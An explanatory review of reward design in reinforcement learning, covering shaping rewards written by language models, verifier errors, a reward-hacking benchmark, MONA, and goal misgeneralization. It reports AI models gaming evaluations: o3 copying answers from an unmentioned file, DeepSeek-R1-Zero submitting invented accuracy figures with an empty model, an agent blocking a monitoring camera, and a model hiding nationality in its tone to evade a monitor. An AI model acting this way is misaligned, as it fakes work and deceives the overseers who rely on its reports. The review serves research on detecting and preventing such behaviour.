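Some of the rewards would have failed with any algorithm. For 53% of the experts, the best policy under the submitted reward did badly when food and water were 15 steps apart instead of 5. Most participants (83%) had ranked the states by how desirable they seemed and given each a number, without working out what those numbers would add up to over time.

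One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward never eats, so its true score is zero, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns up to 0.3 points per step. If thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, as in the original task, an agent that sets out for food 15 steps away will be thirsty before it arrives about four times in five. Even if it arrives without getting thirsty, it earns about 4.5 points on the way there and 10 while eating, then loses 15 on the way back, for a total of −0.5 over 40 steps.

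Tuning a shaping reward by trial and error is less risky when the true reward is kept separate, because designers can still judge the results by the true reward. Knox and colleagues accept this kind of tuning. They also accept revising the true reward when an agent's behaviour shows designers that they had misunderstood what they wanted. They object to changing the task definition just because an algorithm performs poorly on the current one.

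### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards as Python functions. Each function received the true reward and returned a modified one for training, and the researchers recorded the success rate separately.

Most of the tasks were small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one condition, agents trained on the model's first draft of the reward. In another, the model could revise the reward up to three times after short training runs, using the results and warnings about likely faults. The table shows average success rates over ten runs, in per cent.

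| Task | True reward only | First draft | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Shaping helped most where agents had almost no success without it. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where agents learned something from the true reward alone, every kind of shaping in the table lowered the average success rate.

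Wang and colleagues found that success rates across first-draft reward functions for DoorKey had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when they repeated the training with one reward function. A designer who tests one draft may therefore learn little about how good the next one will be.

The most damaging fault was a small bonus that agents could collect repeatedly. One draft gave 0.02 points for every forward step, so 50 steps earned a full point. The agent walked in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. Another draft gave one-off bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, whose total is easy to bound, but it also gave 0.01 per step for holding the key until the door opened. The agent therefore earned more by waiting to open the door. With this draft, it succeeded 29% of the time in a short training run. After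 the model removed the holding bonus and made other changes, the agent reached 99% success in full training.

Other drafts misread the environment, for example by treating the action number for "turn left" as a direction of travel. In a later test with a complete description of the actions and available data, automated checks found no such errors.

One of the automatic warnings compares the two kinds of reward and alerts the model to possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. This would catch the agent walking in circles, but it can also flag an agent that is making progress and has not yet succeeded. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing the warning raised KeyCorridor's success rate from 71% to 100%. The simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The warning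 therefore appeared after every training run, and the model kept removing useful parts of its reward.

When the model had only the success rate and the average reward to guide its revisions, agents reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%, although the DoorKey difference could be due to chance.

Revision was harder to justify when the model already had the list of common mistakes and a full description of the environment for its first draft. Wang and colleagues compared first drafts with revised rewards for three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On KeyCorridor, Claude Opus 5 rose from 84.2% to 99.9% after revision, while Haiku fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. Much of the benefit in the main table may therefore come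 from telling the model about common mistakes, which designers can do before any training.

### Writing two rewards and plotting both returns

Knox recommends writing a reward that measures only what the designers want, then adding shaping as a second function if necessary. During training, designers should plot the true return and the shaped return on the same graph. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the shaping. In the DoorKey example, the shaped return would look good while the success rate stayed near 5%.

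A plot of the true and shaped returns is of little use when success is very rare, because the true return can stay at zero whether the intermediate rewards are slowly helping or misleading the agent. A rising shaped return may then be an early sign of progress or of reward hacking. Designers need to run more attempts or examine the agent's behaviour to tell which.

Both curves can also rise while the aids limit the agent's final performance. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping may speed up learning but lower the best performance the agent can reach, without the designer noticing. If success climbs from 10% to 70% and levels off, the plot doesn't show whether 100% was possible. Training further without the aids, or restarting with different ones, may reveal a better policy, but neither is certain to.

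The plot also cannot reveal a mistake in the true reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods in which language models write training rewards without seeing the reward supplied with the environment. On simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the supplied reward. Two of the researchers watched the results and judged all nine unnatural. They then wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores.

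## When the sparse reward is inaccurate or seldom measured

If a humanoid scores well while hopping and facing backwards, the true reward is faulty. Keeping that reward separate from the intermediate rewards cannot correct the fault, because separation preserves the designers' formula whether or not it measures what they want. Potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the verifier is wrong. If that policy is an exploit, good shaping will help the agent find it sooner.

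Let Ĵ be the return that the designers' formula computes, and J the return they want. If the two differ by at most ε for every policy, the policy with the highest Ĵ falls short of the best possible J by at most 2ε, because its own score may be too high by ε and the best policy's score too low by ε. Since ε must cover every policy, it can be large even for a verifier that is right about 99% of ordinary answers. A model that writes only wrong answers that the verifier accepts can score 1 while solving nothing, which puts ε at 1.

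Three problems can affect Premise A (accuracy), and each needs a different remedy. A model may fool the verifier, so that wrong results count as right. An outcome measure may work as designed but leave out something people care about. Or the true judgement may be accurate but take so much time or money that people can make it only occasionally.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in language-model training and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts a fraction p of wrong answers and rejects a fraction q of correct ones. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 1 − q and wrong ones earn p, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the model still learns in the right direction, but the signal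 is 70% as strong.

Some models tolerate far more noise than that. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and one model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors if they depend on what it writes, but not if they are random. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on arithmetic problems, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker accepted these responses only half the time, the model did not learn to use the word. In another study, an AI judge scored stock openings too highly, and 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought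 Process:". PURE's verifier made this learnable kind of error when it accepted repetitive responses because their final answers were right.

Whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks. Programs that compare mathematical answers tend to be too strict. Four common configurations accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. Software tests tend to be too lenient. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

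Most of these rates were measured on a fixed set of responses, but a verifier's accuracy can change as the model improves. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### How often models take the shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often finished models exploit weaknesses in a task's evaluation when an honest solution is available. Each model works as an agent in a sealed environment with a command line, Python and a set of files. The four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, investigating faults in logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing missing records. Each has six steps, which the agent can attempt separately or in chains where later steps need the output of earlier ones.

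A grader outside the environment recomputes the correct results, partly on hidden data. Separate rules search the record of commands and file access for six kinds of exploit:

- reading answers from files that are not part of the task
- tampering with the code that measures success
- faking the output of a step the agent skipped
- satisfying a parser or a stand-in metric without doing the work
- tailoring a solution to the visible checks
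- crashing or stalling the grader.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It copied the answers from a precomputed file that the instructions never mentioned, using two tool calls instead of about eight. The answer was correct, so a score based on correctness alone would have missed the exploit. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that the checker never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

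Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of runs with an exploit for five of them, on standard tasks and on harder versions that required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

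The two DeepSeek models have the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly on example responses, and produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Their exploit rates are far apart, with 95% intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman calls the comparison both controlled and observational, but "observational" is more accurate because all of the post-training differed. The benchmark also tests models after training, so it can't show whether R1-Zero learned to take shortcuts from a flawed outcome reward, a flawed auxiliary reward or something else.

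Some of the rates by task family need caution. The stated sample sizes imply about 70 observations per model in each family, so the lowest possible nonzero rate is about 1.4%, yet the published rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The overall gap between the sibling models is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

Exploits became much more common when a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against criteria hidden from the agent. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can't check its own work. That is plausible, but each model attempted only five chains of each length, and longer chains also require more work, which could also explain the increase.

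Designers can remove many of these opportunities. Thaman restricted access to files, checked intermediate steps and protected the evaluation code, which cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The individual rates of the 13 models average 4.6% rather than 6.5%, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the rate fell. These changes target known exploits, and a more capable agent may find others.

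Rewarding partial success does not close a loophole either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared partial credit for each coding test passed with an all-or-nothing reward, and the final rate of hacking was nearly the same with both.

### A correct measurement of the wrong thing

Better security does not help when the verifier works perfectly but checks too little. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models must infer a general rule from examples. The checker tests only whether the answer labels each example correctly, so a model can pass by listing the labels without finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has a similar limit. It verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone else has to check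 that the statement expresses the intended problem.

A correct answer reached by bad reasoning deserves full reward if the designers care only about the final answer. If they also want valid reasoning, accepting it is an error, specifically a false acceptance, even though the verifier compared the answer with the answer key correctly.

Giving the sparse reward priority can make an omission from it worse. Suppose a vase stands in the ten-step corridor, and walking round it takes the robot two extra moves. With no limit on moves and γ at 0.9, the direct route earns 0.39 and the careful one 0.31. The designers forgot to include the vase in the true reward, but an auxiliary reward happens to subtract 0.1 from the return for breaking it. When the two rewards are added, the careful route has the higher return, 0.31 against 0.29. If the designers then fade out the auxiliary reward, the best policy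 knocks over the vase. Fading has removed the auxiliary reward's influence on the final policy, as intended, but that reward was the only part of the training signal that represented the vase.

Before giving a sparse reward priority, designers need to ask whether any auxiliary reward is for something they want for its own sake. If so, it belongs in the true reward. A penalty for breaking a vase is easy to add once someone has thought of it, but it is harder to add qualities such as clarity or good judgement, which people can recognise but can't readily turn into a program.

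### When people can judge only a few attempts

A careful expert may be able to judge such qualities but need hours for each result. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system well when good judgements are scarce or the work is too difficult for people to judge unaided. One framework for handling scarce judgements is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, from 2016. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, but the designers care about that reward on all of them. Signals that are easier to obtain, such as a quick rating or an automatic check, are available on every attempt. PURE's best run used roughly this setup, with correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems and process rewards on all of them.

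The agent would learn very slowly if it ignored every attempt without a true reward. It can safely use those attempts to learn how its actions change the environment, which requires no reward. Signals that are easy to measure can also help to choose which attempts an expert should examine. The most ambitious option is to train a model on the examined attempts to predict the true reward from these signals, then use its estimates for the rest.

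In this last use, an easily measured signal serves only as evidence about the reward and is not rewarded for its own sake. If a cleaning robot hides dirt under a rug, a camera image shows a clean floor, but a thorough inspection gives a low score. A good predictor of the reward would learn from that inspection to give the camera less weight when the rug has moved. If the designer instead added a bonus for a clean camera image, the bonus would keep rewarding the robot for hiding dirt.

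A small random sample of expert judgements can correct the average of a biased proxy score. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts, which all receive a proxy score, and an expert judges 100 of them, chosen at random. If about half succeed, the expert's scores alone estimate the success rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The designers could instead average the proxy score over all 10,000 attempts, then add the average of the expert's score minus the proxy score on the 100. This estimate is right on average, however biased the proxy score is. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, its standard error is about 2 percentage points.

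The correction applies to the policy that made those attempts, and training changes the policy. If 1% of attempts use a trick that earns an undeservedly high proxy score, 100 random judgements will miss the trick 37% of the time. When they miss it, a predictor fitted to those judgements has no data showing that the trick should score lower. Training then makes the trick more common because the predictor scores it highly, and the policy produces more of the attempts for which the predictor has the fewest true labels. Old labels can't correct this, so the expert has to judge what the new policy does.

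### Refreshing a proxy with new expert judgements

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks without a simple verifier. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models stood in for human experts and gave each output a written assessment and a score. Between consultations with the expert, a proxy judge built from the same model as the one being trained supplied the reward.

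They first trained directly on up to about 100,000 of the expert's scores, which raised the average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. They then measured how much of that gain cheaper methods could recover.

With a fixed proxy judge, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even at the best point found, training had recovered only 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for research plans. Regularly collecting new expert assessments of the model's latest work and retraining the proxy on them gave much better results. For research plans, this recovered the full gain with a tenth as many expert judgements. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with as few as a twentieth as many judgements, and all of it with a third as many.

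Ye and Benton also give an approximation for what one training step does to the true return:

change in J ∝ average of (proxy advantage × expert advantage)

The average is over responses the current policy generates. If the proxy and the expert tend to agree about which responses are better than average, the step should help. Their agreement fell during training, and fell faster when the proxy was easy to over-optimise. The expert's scores sometimes fell while the measured agreement was still positive, so the approximation was not always reliable.

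A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update, but one trained only on the expert's written assessments did as well as one trained on both. Adding examples or marking guidelines to the proxy's prompt, without retraining it, recovered at most about 35% of the gain. Choosing the responses on which the proxy disagreed most with the expert, or was least consistent, was no better than choosing at random.

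These results are encouraging for tasks where true judgements are scarce, but the expert was another AI model. Human experts may disagree with each other more, or overlook faults that a trained model learns to hide. Even when the model trained on the expert's scores, its responses lost their variety if training went on too long, and the researchers chose by hand where to stop. They trained with each method only once or twice.

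### The case for taking the outcome out of charge

All these remedies are meant to make the outcome reward more accurate or more available. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that some future systems should not be optimized for a long-horizon outcome reward at all. An agent that learns from the final result can discover early actions that make a later evaluation easier to pass. If people don't understand the strategy, they may not notice the problem or know how to change the reward.

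MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of crediting an action with all the rewards that follow it, MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer. The overseer can be a person, an AI model or a hand-written rule, provided that the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards.

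Approval is a form of reward shaping, but contrary to the usual aim of shaping, MONA relies on approval for all the agent's foresight. In this respect it resembles the horizon-shortening method HuRL at λ = 0, except that HuRL later restores the original problem and MONA never does.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An AI rater scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes.

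| Choice of tests | Score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't influence the choice of tests, so the agent learns to write thorough ones even if nobody notices that trivial tests are part of a trick.

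Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, and each had ten runs.

In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, what would happen if trivial and thorough tests scored equally in the first step. MONA would then give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner replied that the rater was told to judge only correctness but probably favoured thorough tests a little, as a person might. The team did not test a reward for correctness alone. MONA's success here therefore probably depended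 on the overseer rating the first step of the trick slightly below honest work, even without understanding why it was worse.

### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

The second experiment used an outcome measure that left out something people cared about. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

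With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's when the two were identical. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the decisions changed too. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on its decisions.

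In the third experiment, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the attempt after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a neural-network agent from the original project's released data. The agent used this hack in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA, when it behaved as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

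That last figure depends on an unusually good overseer. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, which designers won't have for a new task. When Heath replaced it with an approval model learned from data, the best agent still never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of attempts. These trials ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have needed more training. An agent that usually fails at the task also provides little evidence about whether it would hack if it were more capable.

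### What MONA gives up

Approval loses its protective effect if it depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of a model finish each attempt and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide hints about nationality in the summary, because the frozen model responded to them. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards the action based on it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

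The overseer must therefore judge plans by foresight, which limits what the agent can learn. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved it in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Winning is an accurate reward in Go, so giving it up would have gained nothing. When the reward may be wrong, an unfamiliar strategy that scores highly could be either a discovery or an exploit.

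Designers can let the agent look several steps ahead instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent complete the task despite poor approval, but the hacking returned when the horizon was too long. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for systems whose mistakes people might not detect, and for cases where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable.

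MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that such hacks are easier to detect than multi-step plans, so designers should make each step small enough to evaluate properly.

An overseer may approve a step because they wrongly predict its long-run results. Filan asked Lindner about this objection, which the researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an AI system writes the opening paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves it because they expect a good book. If the opening is actually leading towards propaganda, the approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan. MONA removes the agent's incentive to arrange high approval later, but it still rewards the agent for making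 the present step look promising.

Designers could look for such mistakes by measuring outcomes after training without using them as rewards, as the MONA paper did with separate programming tests. But if designers keep revising the approval until the measured outcomes improve, they are again selecting for those outcomes and for any flaws in how they measure them.

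## When the learned goal differs from the reward

Premise D (transmission) requires that a system in a new situation still pursue what the sparse reward ranks highly. The shaping theorems, constraints and gates concern how policies score in training, so they don't establish that this premise holds. The cleanest test is to train an agent on an accurate reward with no shaping, then change the setting and see what the agent pursues.

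### An accurate reward and a moved coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and tries to reach a coin at the far right, which is its only source of reward.

In the best-known experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of a version of the game, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The training objective contained only the reward for the coin and a small bonus for varied actions, which favours no direction, so the agents were never rewarded for moving right itself.

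Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small lead probably came from being better at staying alive. In one level, the agent ran past the coin and then jumped against the end wall indefinitely.

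Researchers need a test for whether such an agent "pursues" the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compare whether a policy's behaviour in the new setting is better explained by its heading for some goal or by its following a fixed rule from observations to actions. If the goal explains the behaviour better and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. For routes they constructed in a small grid, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that a policy heading competently for the wrong place had a goal, and about 7% for a policy that mostly wandered. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

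Unlike a reward hacker, which scores well on a faulty reward, the CoinRun agents scored badly on a correct one once the coin had moved. Designers who have written down the true reward separately can therefore detect this failure by computing that reward in new settings, though they still have to think of the right settings to try.

### How much variation an agent needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. Mice trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

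In the 2% experiment, an agent could ignore the coin and lose very little return. If an agent that only runs right misses the coin in about 45% of the randomised levels, as Armstrong's crude program did, it misses the coin in about 0.9% of all training levels. A designer who tests Premise C (attainment) by checking that an agent is within one percentage point of the best possible score would pass both this agent and one that seeks coins.

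Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the true goal and a proxy call for different behaviour in a fraction α of training situations, and pursuing the proxy is also best for the true goal in the rest. An agent that always pursues the proxy then falls at most α short of the best average return on the true goal. If training only gets within ε of that best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this agent.

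If such situations make up a fraction β of those the agent meets after training, and it loses more than C in each by pursuing the proxy, its average loss is more than βC. With α and ε at 0.01, β at 0.9 and C at 0.8, an agent that lost at most 0.01 in training loses more than 0.72 afterwards. The theorem proves only that this can happen, and the agents trained with 2% random coins did much better than its worst case.

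Their remedy is to change which situations the agent trains on. A second program looks for situations where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best achievable true return and the agent's own, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores moved coins will then meet more of them. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, the agent loses at most ε of true return on any mixture of the available situations. The proof assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in, so perfect play in all of them is possible in principle. In grid-world experiments, existing versions of this method were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but some of their agents still misgeneralized.

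The method needs a simulator that can produce the revealing situations and a true reward that is accurate in them. Premise A (accuracy) must therefore hold in rare situations designers may never have considered.

Better shaping cannot replace varying the coin's position during training. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is next to the end wall, so a potential based on distance to the coin gives almost the same rewards as one based on distance to the wall, and neither gives the agent a reason to prefer the coin.

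Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing information after training. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no reward. An algorithm then proposed two reward functions that fitted the original training data, and a person could choose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two proposals needed no human choice and got the coin in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but the agent trained on the chosen reward still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the algorithm is proprietary to the company that employs two of them.

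### Proxies that nobody rewarded

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the problem of intermediate rewards. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

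The agent came to treat keys, a means of opening chests, as an end, even though the designer had added no reward for them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to seek keys partly because keys are less sparse than opened chests. More generally, they expect agents to learn proxies that accompany reward in training and are simpler or more frequent than the intended goal.

The learning algorithm also creates its own intermediate signals. The CoinRun agents used an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network, the policy, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the value of each state and guides the updates. The critic would have influenced training even without any hand-written aids. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable,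 the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value.

Hubinger and others had warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that if a complex task contains many such proxies for its training objective, it may be very hard to predict which one a trained system will pursue. Their main concern was what they call mesa-optimization, in which a model learns to carry out its own search for ways to achieve a goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that their own experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

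If this argument is right, keeping the rewards separate protects the true reward from proxies the designers add, but not from proxies the agent learns in training. An intermediate reward could make the problem worse by strengthening an easy proxy, such as collecting keys. It could also help if it rewards a feature of the true objective that the agent would otherwise overlook, and if the training situations let the agent distinguish that feature.

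Sometimes the training reward does not determine which goal is right. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the designers wanted lines, but training gave the agents no way to learn whether colour or shape mattered.

### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

All these agents learned to pursue something that accompanied reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should generally expect this, and that trained agents will probably not make reward their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over a finished task when it can have only one.

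Turner's example is an AI that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Suppose the AI later works out that the button causes these changes. It has never been rewarded for acting in order to get the button pressed, so he sees no reason for it to start pressing the button itself.

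Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects as much as it favours agents that care about reward. In CoinRun, the end of the level takes the place of the red object. Turner also argues that theorems about convergence to the best policy don't apply to realistic agents, because they will never try every action. He later limited the essay's scope to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without learning a model of the world.

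In a companion essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), Turner compares a training signal to a chisel, which need not look like the statue. On this view, shaping is legitimate even when it rewards things the designers don't ultimately want, provided it builds the right habits. He also rejects trying to write a perfect objective and make the system care only about it, because a system that cares about evaluations has a reason to look for errors in them.

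This makes the separation of rewards less important, but it also makes policy invariance less reassuring, because two rewards with the same best policy could build different habits during training. The reward's accuracy still matters, because an exploit that the agent finds by chance is reinforced like any other successful action. Turner proposes keeping the reward button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. Developers who train a model against a hackable verifier have not done this, since the model can find exploits during training.

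In the discussion of the essay, the reviewer Olli Järviniemi agreed that reward does not by definition become the goal, but later clarified that it still might in practice. Järviniemi considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and gives Claude Sonnet 3.7's hacking of software tests as an example. That example is hard to interpret, because a model that exploits tests out of a trained habit might behave the same as one that seeks reward.

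Another commenter suggested that some of the disagreement was about wording. A training algorithm searches for policies with high reward, but the resulting policy does not necessarily seek reward. Turner replied that some researchers do claim that the policy seeks reward, and cited a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Bengio later seemed to soften this claim.

The disagreement matters for designers who fade out an auxiliary reward. If a system seeks reward and knows that a bonus has ended, it no longer has a motive to do what earned it. If Turner is right, the habits that the bonus built may outlast it. A reward-seeker would also try to exploit any error in the true reward, so Premise A would matter even more.

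### Fitting a reward too closely or too loosely

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers an AI that nobody has built yet. It would plan with a model of the world and judge plans by a learned estimate of future reward, as he thinks the human brain does. This estimate would act as the AI's desires. Training brings those desires closer to the reward, but only through situations the AI has experienced. For example, Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so his brain has never received the reward that would make him want them.

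The system can only estimate the reward for a new plan by extrapolating from past rewards. The actual reward can correct a mistaken estimate only after the system has acted, which may be too late if the action was harmful or prevented further correction.

More training would bring the system's learned goals closer to the reward, but Byrnes argues that the goals would then fit the reward's mistakes too. If people penalise an AI when they notice it misleading them, "don't get caught being misleading" fits their feedback better than "don't be misleading". He expects the system to learn the rule "don't get caught being misleading" first, in which case stopping training early would not help.

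Stopping the updates also has drawbacks. The system's desires would depend on the order of its experiences, which Byrnes considers a minor problem. His larger worry, for which he offers no solution, is that these desires would rest on vague concepts such as human flourishing, which the system might apply to unfamiliar situations in ways people would reject.

Ending training with a stage that uses the true reward alone involves the same tradeoff. A longer final stage would remove more of the intermediate rewards' influence, but it would also fit the system more closely to any errors in the true reward. In CoinRun, even a long final stage on the original levels would not help, because running right already earns the full reward there.

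One commenter doubted that an advanced AI would extend its concepts so badly. The commenter suggested that it might think a new case through as people do, using moral intuitions from its training, and that Claude Opus models arguably did this already. The commenter also argued that people learn much of their morality from culture. In the post, Byrnes answers a similar objection by noting that the internet is full of science fiction, so a language model's sensible verdict on a strange scenario doesn't show how it would handle something truly new.

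### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model can learn a bad habit from training only on correct outcomes. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

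Azarbal and colleagues first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They then kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained the model on them with the instruction removed from the prompts. After this training, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in during training, the hacking rate fell.

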